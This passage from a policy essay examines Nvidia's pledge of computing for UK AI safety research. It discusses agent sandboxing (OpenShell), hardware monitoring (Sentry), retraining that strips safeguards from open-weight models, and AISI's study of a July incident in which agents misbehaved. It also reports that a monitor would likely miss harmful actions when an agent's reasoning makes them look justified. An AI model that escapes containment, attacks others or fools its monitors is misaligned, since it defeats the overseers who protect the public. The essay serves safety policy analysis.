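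A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, retraining a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours. Training it from scratch on, say, 500 billion tokens takes about 14,000 GPU-hours. A group that only wants to test existing safeguards can therefore do a hundred retrainings in under 1,000 GPU-hours, but a group that wants to build better safeguards into the training has to train a model from scratch for every variant it tries.

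Retraining a model also takes more memory than running it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The usual method of full training needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 GPUs that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The GPUs also need a fast shared network, so the technical architecture of Nvidia's donation, which is undecided, matters a good deal for this work. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less memory, but a safeguard that withstands them may still fail under full retraining.

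Researchers need their own computing for this because commercial services give them too little control. Companies that let customers retrain their models normally screen out the material this test requires. On their own machines, researchers can choose the data, watch the model's internal activity, and keep the weakened copies secure.

Nvidia already publishes a safety procedure for companies that adopt open-weight models. It recommends scanning the model for weaknesses, training it further on safety data, and then adding filters that block unsafe behaviour while it runs. This helps protect a company and its customers from unsafe behaviour by the company's own copy, but it doesn't change the original model, which others can still download.

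### OpenShell and Sentry

AISI concluded from the July incident that containment should not depend on a model behaving well. Nvidia's two tools follow the same principle. The company launched them on 28 September 2026, about two weeks before the pledge, as parts of what it calls the Open Agent Safety Platform. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the platform as combining software controls with monitoring in hardware.

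As NVIDIA describes the OpenShell software, each agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limits on the files and networks it can reach. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests against the operator's rules and by default refuses any that the rules do not permit. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys, so the agent never handles them. A gateway manages many sandboxes at once. A policy prover uses formal logic to check whether the rules permit more than the operator intended, and produces a concrete example if they do.

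The supervisor can allow an agent to read from a service while blocking it from writing to it. In the July case, AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Such a rule would have let them download code from GitHub but not submit any. It doesn't help when an agent's job is to submit code, because the operator then has to tell harmful submissions from useful ones.

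That is a task for monitoring, and Sentry is Nvidia's reference design for it. Sentry runs on a separate Nvidia processor, the BlueField-4, so that the agent cannot see it or switch it off. According to a personal blog post, *After the Breakouts, Nvidia Opens a Hardware-Backed Safety Platform* (Mchunu, 2026), it can also quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Recognising harm is harder than responding quickly, because a monitor has to do so even when the agent's account of its behaviour is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. British researchers could usefully use some of the donated computing to work on this problem.

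Outside opinion of the platform has come mostly from partners and analysts. Abinaya (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* that more than 100 organisations back it, but their backing is better evidence of commercial interest than of effectiveness. In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, written before the full platform launched, the analyst firm Futurum Group credits OpenShell's detailed rules with catching failures that broader ones miss, but also sees "a gap still to close". This is a judgement of OpenShell's design, which is weaker evidence than a count of the attacks it stops.

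The pledge provides for research using both OpenShell and Sentry, but OpenShell results would be easier for others to reproduce. OpenShell is open-source software that works with open and closed models on many kinds of machine, so a group anywhere could repeat an experiment on it. Sentry currently needs BlueField-4 processors, which the cloud companies would have to install, and a laboratory without them could not check the findings. Whether using the donor's tools also biases the research is a separate question.

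British researchers could produce the missing count themselves by running the same agent on the same tasks with OpenShell on and off. They could not reuse AISI's 100 simulations as they are, because a language model generates a made-up result for every command, which leaves no network traffic for the supervisor to block. They would have to build a closed network with working copies of services such as GitHub and run the agents on that.

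## The argument that safety researchers lack computing power

A closed network full of working agents would need many GPUs. Supporters of Nvidia's pledge argue that the British researchers best able to run such experiments do not have those GPUs.

### The supporters' case

Jensen Huang argues that "AI capability and safety must advance together". Dina reports that he also called safety an essential engineering challenge and said that Britain brings world-class scientific rigour to it. Engineers normally test a product more thoroughly as it becomes more powerful and more people use it. If AI companies keep adding computing to make agents more capable while the people who test agents get no more, a growing part of what agents can do will reach the public untested. According to The News International, Huang expects the donated computing to help British researchers strengthen the safeguards on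 increasingly powerful AI.

Ministers talked more about the researchers than about the agents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the donation a vote of confidence in British research, particularly on the safety of the most advanced models. He said it would help innovators get "the resources they need to bring their ideas to life", the Times of Oman reported. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it would help British researchers lead.

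Jakob Foerster's laboratory, BOLD, was looking for outside computing well before October. In August, AMD signed a memorandum with the University of Oxford to explore giving BOLD up to £5 million worth of computing (Sencicle, 2026, *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford*).

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies are putting AI agents into wide use quickly, and some agents have already done harm.
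2. Finding out how an agent behaves takes large-scale computing, because testers have to run it thousands of times.
3. Universities and public bodies have far less computing than AI companies.
4. Britain has researchers who know how to do this work.
5. Donated computing therefore buys safety research that would not otherwise happen.

Few people dispute that agents are spreading or that some have caused trouble. trend.at mentions an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and an open letter from about 300 experts calling for stricter, internationally coordinated regulation. Britain's expertise is also fairly well established, at least in government. Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The universities are less ready. According to the University of Oxford, BOLD was still recruiting fellows when it launched, so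 some of the intended users of Nvidia's machines may not have started work yet.

### How far behind the universities are

The most quoted figures are from before 2025. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week survey of academic AI researchers in April 2024, who were recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster did not let one job run across several machines. The sample is small and made up of volunteers, and people short of GPUs may have been more likely to reply. Two American computer scientists still relied on the survey in November 2026, in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), so it seems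 nobody has done a better one.

Larger studies of published papers have since also arrived at a figure of four GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to extract the computing details and found a median of four GPUs. Only about one paper in six gave a number, so they also surveyed 229 first authors. Among the 140 papers for which they could compare the two sources, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper listed, often because the paper left out some experiments, and 15% reported using fewer. The true median is therefore probably somewhat higher than four.

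University hardware has improved since the 2024 survey, mainly because the chips are faster. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that gave both the type and the number of GPUs, it multiplied the number by the chip's rated speed. The median total rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly the rated speed of four of Nvidia's A100 chips, launched in 2020. Papers on agents were among those with the most powerful hardware, which supports the claim that this research is expensive. The sample includes companies' papers, which reported more computing than the rest, so the median for universities alone is probably lower.

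A fourteenfold rise in five years is about 1.7 times a year, and companies' machines have grown faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled public data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year, against 1.9 times for the leading public ones. At those rates the gap doubles about every two years. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% to 80%. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the shares are rough, but an error large enough to reverse the trend is very unlikely. The biggest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. Bristol's Isambard-AI has about 5,000, and AI safety researchers share it with other scientists.

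Safety researchers don't need a computer as large as Colossus, but many of the experiments they want to do are too big for the machines they have. Four GPUs provide 672 GPU-hours in a week, which is not enough for 3,000 runs of an agent even at the fast speed assumed earlier. Replaying the July incident with 3,000 runs for every combination would occupy the same four GPUs for more than two years. Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated from a few timed training steps that a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the size that the *Deep Ignorance* team trained, would take 170 days to train on four A100s. At that rate, a doctoral student who wanted to compare five ways of building in safeguards would need more than two years for the training alone.

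AI companies have the machines, but their safety teams have to compete for them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes how capability research, safety research and paying customers all draw on the same chips. Its model assumes that safety gets 5% of the total, but the competition itself is real. Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool" and has said that demand usually exceeds supply. The pledge has the advantage of avoiding this competition, because only safety researchers may use the computing.

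### Whether more computing would mean more safety research

The supporters are right that safety researchers lack computing power, but their conclusion also assumes that researchers would do useful work with more of it.

Studies of citations offer little support for this argument. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that Chen and colleagues studied, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic and other differences, they found that ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations. Hao and colleagues also conclude that adding GPUs does not in itself make research more influential.

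A supporter might reply that this should not be given too much weight, because citations measure attention. A careful demonstration that an agent misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs is useful but unlikely to be widely cited. Chen and colleagues also measured the size of the machines but not how long anyone used them, and hours of use matter most for studying rare behaviour. More importantly, both studies cover only experiments that were carried out, so they miss any group that dropped an idea for lack of GPUs. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware, although saying so did not commit them to anything.

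The British government set up the two named laboratories to find ways of managing with less computing, which is a more awkward fact for supporters. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, presents the award as a recognition that Britain cannot compete with big technology companies on cash and computing. Giving such laboratories more GPUs is consistent with that aim, because researchers who claim that a method using less computing works as well as one using more have to run both. But that is a reason to give them computing for their existing research, most of which is not about safety.

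BOLD and SOFAIR also expect computing from the state, and BOLD perhaps from AMD, so some of the safety work they do on Nvidia's machines would probably have happened anyway. The argument that researchers lack computing power is much stronger for small groups in the wider safety community, many of which have neither a public allocation nor a cloud budget.

Whether such groups benefit depends on how Nvidia or its partners allocate the computing time. Researchers anywhere in the United States can apply for time on shared national machines, but between 2014 and 2023 those at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. Well-equipped universities have staff who know how to apply. Reserving time for small groups, with a short application form, would strengthen the supporters' argument more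 than another large grant to Oxford.

### Staff, engineers and time

The pledge does not pay for staff. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that a shortage of specialists may be one reason so little of this research gets done. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists both the concentration of skilled people and unequal access to computing among the causes of the divide in AI research. Neither estimates the size of the shortage in Britain, but AI companies can pay far more than university salary scales allow.

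By a rough calculation, a shortage of staff could come to limit the named laboratories more than a shortage of computing. The government's grant to BOLD and SOFAIR totals at most £10 million a year, or $13 million at $1.30 to the pound. If only a quarter of Nvidia's computing went to the three named institutions, they would receive $12.5 million of it a year, nearly as much as the whole grant, which has to cover fellows, students and everything else.

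Supporters have two replies. The first is that good machines help universities recruit, since some researchers leave for companies partly to get computing power. The second is that computing can do some of the work of staff, as when AISI had a language model read its transcripts. *Expert Survey* recommends that governments encourage this use of AI models to speed up reliability and security research. A sceptical research manager might find the second reply stronger, but object that somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth doing and notice when the grading model is wrong.

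Safety researchers also lack engineering support. Running an experiment on several hundred GPUs takes people who can connect the machines, restart failed jobs and find out why the experiment has slowed down. A cloud company's staff would look after the hardware but not the experiment. Nvidia has already given engineering help to the groups behind BOLD, and AMD's memorandum with Oxford covers software optimisation and open-source tools as well as computing. A small group could easily benefit more from a computing allocation that came with a few engineers than from a larger allocation without them.

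Computing power hardly matters for some safety research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics what held back their work with human participants. Respondents ranked lack of time highest, then funding, then access to good participants. A study of whether people notice an agent's mistakes before approving its actions would face these limits, and more GPUs would not ease them.

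### Access to unreleased models

Safety researchers also need access to new models, which GPUs cannot provide. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, weeks before the pledge, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Some later reports wrongly call the request a ban.

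The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported this in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) on 12 October, two days before Huang spoke in London. AISI's study of the July incident includes results for Mythos 5.1, so the institute evidently got access to it eventually.

Supporters can fairly answer that most university researchers would not have tested unreleased models anyway. Hao and colleagues found that academic and industrial papers on large models used the open-weight Llama family more than any other. Access to an open-weight model is free, so computing is the main cost. But the results are hard to apply to the agents that most people use. If two successive models from one company can differ as much as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in AISI's simulations, a result from an open-weight model is weak evidence about a closed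 one. Methods transfer between models better than results do, so the donated computing would be well used to develop tests for AISI to run.

### What cash could buy instead

Cash would cover every shortage described so far except access to models that companies refuse to share. It might also buy more computing than a donation of computing worth the same amount. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. Those prices are out of date, and a university that buys a machine also has to house it and employ someone to run it. Even so, a group that already had a server room and a technician would have done better with cash.

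The supporters' best answer is that nobody offered cash instead. Nvidia makes chips and was offering computing, so the realistic alternative was a smaller donation or none. The survey finding that 85% of academics had no cloud budget also supports their case. If these researchers were not going to buy cloud computing themselves, donated hours would mostly go to experiments they could not otherwise have done. But the donation would free very little cash for salaries, because there was no cloud bill for it to replace.

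### Why ministers value the pledge

Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. British governments have therefore sought influence by testing other countries' models and proposing rules for them. Meese, citing Reuters, writes that the pledge strengthens Britain's ambition to become a global centre for AI governance and safety. The day before, Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, had said that AISI was well placed to lead on global AI regulation.

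The timing suited ministers as well. Three days before the London event, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation. Britain also holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies. As president, it sets the agenda and hosts the summit but cannot bind the other members, so it has to persuade them. Narayan said that safe and secure AI would be central to the presidency. He will find it easier to argue for international testing if British laboratories are visibly doing a lot of it, and with Nvidia's donation the Treasury does not have to pay for the computers.

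Ministers got much of this benefit on the day of the announcement, before Nvidia had signed a contract with any provider. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that the pledge is useful to the government, but little evidence of how useful the computing will be to researchers.

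## The objection that it deepens dependence on American technology

On 15 October, the day after Huang's event, the London business newspaper City AM reported a warning from Indranil Bandyopadhyay that the pledge could deepen Britain's dependence on American technology (Koopman 2026, *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). Bandyopadhyay is a principal analyst at Forrester, which sells technology research and advice to other businesses.

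Bandyopadhyay's worry, narrower than the headline, was that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems, and the stack here is Nvidia's combination of chips and software. If most British groups tested agents inside OpenShell, for instance, their benchmarks might cover the dangers that OpenShell can block better than those it can't.

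Bandyopadhyay thought the computing strengthened Britain's position in AI safety, and he did not ask ministers to refuse it. He wanted AISI and its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to insist on open publication and to tie the work to Britain's own plans for evaluating AI. BOLD and SOFAIR already intend to publish their work, so the publication condition mainly concerns the wider safety community. Tying the work to Britain's plans is harder, because someone in government would have to decide which evaluations the country needs. Bandyopadhyay has no obvious stake in who supplies British researchers, although Forrester's customers include technology vendors.

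### Who else is worried

Other critics worry more about losing access altogether. Four days before the pledge, George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told the Guardian that the country should not depend solely on systems that others could restrict or switch off. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare as areas that now use AI. Williamson was talking mostly about models. He wants Britain to have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, and he suggested that his institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for startups. He was also making a case for the institute's budget, which comes mainly from the government.

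David Sherman works for io.net, a company that rents out GPUs from a network spread across many owners and sites. In *AI ambitions depend on infrastructure UK does not control*, he objects that much of Britain's AI work runs on machines belonging to a handful of global providers. He recommends distributed computing, which io.net sells. In November, Sherman (2026) argued in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* that Britain needs control over computing as well as partnerships with AI companies.

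In December Mark Boost, the chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, called for a change in investment policy to make Britain less vulnerable to foreign decisions. His article is headlined *Why Westminster must treat compute as critical national infrastructure* (Boost, 2026), but British data centres have had that status since September 2024, so his demand about investment is more substantial. Civo competes with the American cloud companies that Boost warns about. It also rents out Nvidia's chips, and might well like to supply some of the donated computing.

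### Five layers of control

Computing sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using and controlling the computing it relies on, whatever foreign firms or governments decide. Companies use "sovereign" more loosely. Nvidia applies it to British projects that run on its chips, and Boost says in a Civo announcement that Nvidia's platform gives British organisations "true sovereign infrastructure". Whether Boost's claim is true depends on the layer of the system.

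The pledge addresses this objection mainly through its plan to house the machines in Britain, where no foreign government can seize them and researchers can keep sensitive data in the country. This is an advantage for a group that stores copies of models with their safeguards removed. However, an operator can shut down a data centre remotely, so housing the machines in Britain does not guarantee that researchers will keep access to them.

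Nvidia has not settled who will own and run the machines. A British operator would be harder for Washington to direct than Microsoft or CoreWeave, but a company's nationality can be unclear. Nscale, the best-known British candidate, chose New York for its £35 billion stock market listing while promising to keep Britain central to its expansion (Koopman, 2026, *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing*).

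Sherman raises the more ordinary risk that any cloud company may reserve scarce machines for larger customers and leave small teams waiting. Researchers using donated hours could easily be among those left waiting. A British provider would have the same incentive to serve larger customers first, so a guarantee of capacity in the contract may matter more to these researchers than the provider's nationality.

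The pledge does nothing to diversify the supply of chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and they are made mostly in Taiwan. Buying from a rival would not necessarily help, because the main alternative, AMD, is also American. Machines that use AMD's chips, such as the University of Cambridge's new AI supercomputer, Zenith, protect Britain against a dispute with Nvidia but hardly protect it against one with the US government.

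The pledge could add most to Britain's dependence through software. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, runs only on Nvidia's chips. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free framework that also works with other makers' hardware, and may never use CUDA directly. But groups that want the most speed often write their own CUDA routines or use a library that contains them. A research programme built on Sentry, which needs Nvidia's BlueField processors, would be much harder to move to other hardware than one built on OpenShell.

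Finally, the pledge does not change Britain's exposure to American law, which binds Nvidia wherever its chips are and any American cloud company operating in Britain. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from such a company even if it stores the data abroad. American export controls can also cover goods made elsewhere with American technology, so even a wholly British operator would have some exposure to them.

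Under a European Union proposal, cloud providers from outside the EU would have to ensure that no law of their home country could compel them to degrade or disrupt their service, according to the law firm BCLP (2026). Nvidia's British partners could offer researchers weaker protection by contract, such as a promise of notice and time to copy their data. The contract could not override an American order to disrupt service, but it could specify what the provider would owe its users in that event.

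### A restriction by the American government

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a plan to ration them worldwide. Britain was one of 18 allies that would have faced few limits. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The history of chip controls therefore gives Britain little reason to expect to be cut off.

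The history of controls on models is less reassuring. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Officials were concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity uses, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

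Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its other models stayed available. The government then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The interruption lasted nearly three weeks.

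If Washington issued a similar order about AI computing in the third year of the pledge, the effect on British researchers would depend mostly on who ran the machines. An American cloud company would have to lock out foreign nationals at once, including most of the researchers, even though the computers were in Britain. If a British company owned the machines, the order might stop Nvidia from paying for the hours, but the GPUs would still work. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and argued against proposals to add one. The British company could keep selling hours to the universities if they could find the money to pay for them.

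A ban on shipments would take longer to harm the research. Installed GPUs can run for years, but the operator would struggle to replace broken parts, could not install newer chips, and might lose Nvidia's software updates and technical support. By the fifth year, British researchers might be testing agents on hardware two generations old. They would still get results, but slowly.

This makes the choice of provider the most useful protection available, and there is no drawback to considering it before Nvidia signs the contracts. The danger is also smaller for safety research than for the areas Williamson listed. A hospital that relies on an AI system cannot wait three weeks for it to come back, but a university group running thousands of simulated attacks usually can, as long as it has kept copies of its data and models elsewhere.

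### The end of the donation

In the second case, which does not require a hostile government, Nvidia stops paying after five years and the laboratories have a large body of code written for its chips.

If the donation ended, researchers could still run their code on Nvidia GPUs rented from any cloud company, or on a public machine such as Isambard-AI. The immediate problem would be cost, because at Nvidia's valuation, replacing all the donated computing would take nearly four times as much money each year as the government's whole grant to BOLD and SOFAIR. The laboratories would have to do less or ask the state for more, and ministers would face pressure to buy Nvidia computing so that existing projects could continue.

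Moving to cheaper chips might save money, but the switch takes work. Code written in PyTorch may need only small changes. AMD offers tools that translate much CUDA code automatically, but programmers often have to tune the result by hand and may have to rewrite routines that use special features of Nvidia's chips. They must also repeat some old experiments to check that the results have not changed, because small numerical differences between chips can alter an agent's choice of words, and one different word early in a run can change the rest of it.

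A laboratory can estimate whether the move is worthwhile:

break-even GPU-hours = cost of moving the code ÷ saving per GPU-hour

Suppose moving a laboratory's code takes two engineers six months, and each costs £80,000 a year. The move then costs £80,000, or about $104,000. If non-Nvidia chips save 50 cents for each equivalent GPU-hour, the laboratory breaks even after 208,000 hours. A group that uses a million hours a year recovers the money in two and a half months. One that uses 10,000 hours a year needs more than 20 years, so it will stay with Nvidia. These figures are invented, and a small group probably has less code to move. But the fixed cost of switching still falls hardest on small users, and the wider safety community probably includes many of them.

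The evidence on whether British users can switch suppliers is mixed. Cambridge's earlier supercomputer, Dawn, used Intel's GPUs, and its successor uses AMD's, so some British scientists already work without Nvidia's chips. But organisations often talk about switching suppliers without doing it. Civo's *The Digital Sovereignty Revolution* (2026), which surveyed British IT managers, found that successful moves to domestic cloud providers had stalled at 15%, despite wide interest in switching. Civo has a commercial interest in such moves, but the low figure does not make it look good. Changing cloud provider is also often easier than changing chips, since the new provider may well use the same ones.

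Researchers can make it easier to switch away from Nvidia's hardware if they start early. A funder could ask each group to write its code in PyTorch where possible, keep any CUDA routines in a separate part of the program, and run a small test once a year on a machine such as Zenith. The test would show which parts had come to depend on Nvidia while the people who wrote them were still around to fix them. For most groups this would take a few days of work a year. Those doing research on Sentry would find the dependence harder to avoid, because Nvidia's processor is part of what they are studying.

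### What defenders of the pledge can reply

Defenders can point out that Isambard-AI already runs on Nvidia's chips, so the donation would bring in more of a technology that British researchers know. This is a good answer to the claim that the pledge creates the dependence, but a weaker one to the worry that each new project on Nvidia's chips makes switching to other chips more expensive.

Refusing the computing would not produce a British substitute, because no British company makes chips that could replace Nvidia's at this scale. The dependence also extends beyond chips. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, a commentary from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, describes Britain as reliant on foreign capital, mostly American, to meet its technology ambitions. It rules out Chinese investment in AI infrastructure as an alternative, but still raises the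 question of how sovereign American-funded infrastructure can be.

This reply is not decisive, because the critics do not want Britain to turn the donation down. Bandyopadhyay wants conditions attached to it, and Sherman accepts that the big American cloud companies should stay. It is fairer to compare the donation on Nvidia's preferred terms with the same donation with some protection for its users. Nvidia might resist a few of those protections, but it seems unlikely to withdraw $250 million of computing because researchers wanted their code to run on AMD's chips too.

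Huang made his own sovereignty argument in London. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*, reports that he told British companies and government agencies not to rely on proprietary models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, for "mission critical" work. He said opacity was unacceptable in some tasks for reasons of trust, regulation, sovereignty and control, and that "you need to have open models" for these. He also said both kinds of model were needed, and that an opaque service was "fine, frankly" for less important work.

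He has a point about the kind of dependence the June order exposed. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it controlled the computers that ran it. Once a British laboratory has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor a foreign government can remove that copy remotely. The large AI companies object that open models lack the same safety guardrails, one of the problems the donated computing is meant to help solve. If British researchers find safeguards that survive retraining, Britain will be able to use open models for more of its critical work.

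Open models still need chips, though, and a laboratory running one on the donated machines would need Nvidia's. Many of the models also come from American or Chinese companies, which could stop releasing new versions. Huang's standard is also awkward for Nvidia, because a buyer who cannot accept an opaque model for critical work has reason to ask about the closed parts of Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has commercial reasons to favour open models, but they do not weaken Huang's argument about control.

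### What the government is doing and what its critics want

The British government had a sovereignty policy before the pledge. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, thinks Britain needs enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter, but doesn't have to own every layer of the technology. A senior official, Oliver Ilott, wants Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. Ministers who think this way can both welcome Nvidia's donation and pay for alternatives to Nvidia.

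The largest measures date from June 2026, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a sovereign compute strategy (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). The table gives the main amounts as listed by Hazell, an enthusiast for public computing who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer with several makers' chips, due in 2030 | £750 million |
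| Of which, specialised chips | £400 million |
| Next national supercomputing service, in Edinburgh | £750 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April | £500 million |
| AI Hardware Innovation Programme | £120 million |

The new AI supercomputer is the measure most relevant to what happens when Nvidia's donation ends. If it opens on time, safety researchers could begin moving their work to it before the five years are over. The move would be easier for groups that had kept their code portable, because the machine would use a mix of chips. But public computing projects often run late, and safety researchers would have to compete with other scientists for time on the machine.

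The £400 million for specialised chips includes a £150 million advance market commitment, a promise by the state to buy a product before it has a wider market. Daws (2026), in *UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts*, reports that the first customers' orders will go to the British chip firms Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Of all the measures, this one most directly addresses the chip layer, which Nvidia's donation does not address. An early order gives a young company income and a demanding user, though it can't guarantee that the chip will work well or that programmers will adopt it.

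Many critics want much more than Nvidia has pledged. In September British technology executives asked for over £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure (Koopman 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). Nvidia's pledge is worth about £190 million, or 1% of that. The executives warned that Britain could otherwise lose resilience and influence (Woollacott 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). In October the trade body UKAI complained that the government's approach was too fragmented and asked for a unified plan in the autumn budget (Woollacott 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). British technology companies would receive much of this money, so their estimate of how much Britain needs deserves some scepticism.

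Academics and think tanks have asked for changes that depend less on new money. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, argues that Britain has the necessary tools but does not connect them. The state pays for computing and research without committing public bodies to adopt the results, and it keeps competition policy separate from sovereignty. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain fund shared open-source work with European and Commonwealth partners. It also supports common cloud standards within NATO, so that allies could pool demand and avoid being tied to one vendor.

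The Bennett School's complaint applies to Nvidia's pledge. Britain is about to receive computing for safety tests while it pays British firms to develop chips for inference, the running of trained models. Most tests of agents consist of inference, so the government could ask some of the groups using Nvidia's machines to repeat their tests on the British chips as these become available. This would show the chip firms what fails under a real workload and the researchers how much of their code works without Nvidia.

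## The objection that the donor has an interest in the results

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI agents run on, and it is offering to pay for research into whether agents are safe. Dina pointed out on the day of the announcement that Nvidia would pay for computing time that its cloud partners sell, on its own chips. Researchers would use part of that time to work with Nvidia's safety tools, OpenShell and Sentry. The cloud companies may well spend some of the income on Nvidia's next generation of chips.

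The donor's interest in the results can be a concern even without fraud. A researcher can report every result honestly and still produce work that makes the donor look good, if the donor influenced which experiments she ran.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

The pledge is too small to be worth much to Nvidia as a way of selling more chips to cloud companies. Nvidia's revenue was more than $200 billion in the year to January 2026, so $50 million is about two hours' sales.

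The market for agents matters far more. A bank will not give an agent access to its accounts until it trusts the agent, and every agent it then deploys uses computing all day. Safety measures use computing too, because a monitor that reads everything an agent does is often a second AI model. In December NVIDIA advertised hardware on which security companies had run such models up to 20 times faster than on existing systems. Its design for safe agents combines OpenShell with NVIDIA processors, servers and the BlueField-4 chip that Sentry needs. OpenShell is free, but the more people build on it, the easier it is for NVIDIA to sell the rest. Companies including IBM, Palantir and CrowdStrike have adopted it, and many Oxford papers using it would encourage others to do the same.

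Nvidia also gains when organisations choose open-weight models, because a hospital or small software company that downloads one will most likely run it on Nvidia's chips. Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, and other large developers can afford to do the same or to bargain hard. Nvidia publishes open models of its own and announced more in December.

These interests do not give Nvidia a reason to hide every danger. A study showing that a closed model attacks strangers would not hurt its business and may even help it sell a sandbox. The awkward findings for Nvidia would be that OpenShell misses common attacks, that no safeguard on an open-weight model survives determined retraining, that a cheap check on an ordinary processor works as well as Sentry, or that companies should hold agents back for a few years. Any bias in the donated research is most likely to appear in work on these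 questions.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and foundations that share open tools for defending software and agents. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that the group had 37 founding partners, including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and the Linux Foundation, and had announced no single platform or release schedule. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* later listed more than 100 members, including Intel but not AMD, Nvidia's closest rival.

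The members plan to find and fix security flaws and to contribute tools. Microsoft's tool uses several agents to find bugs, and Nvidia's, called NOOA, makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. The alliance also wants regulators to treat open models as defensive assets, and warns that blanket restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was then considering whether to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models.

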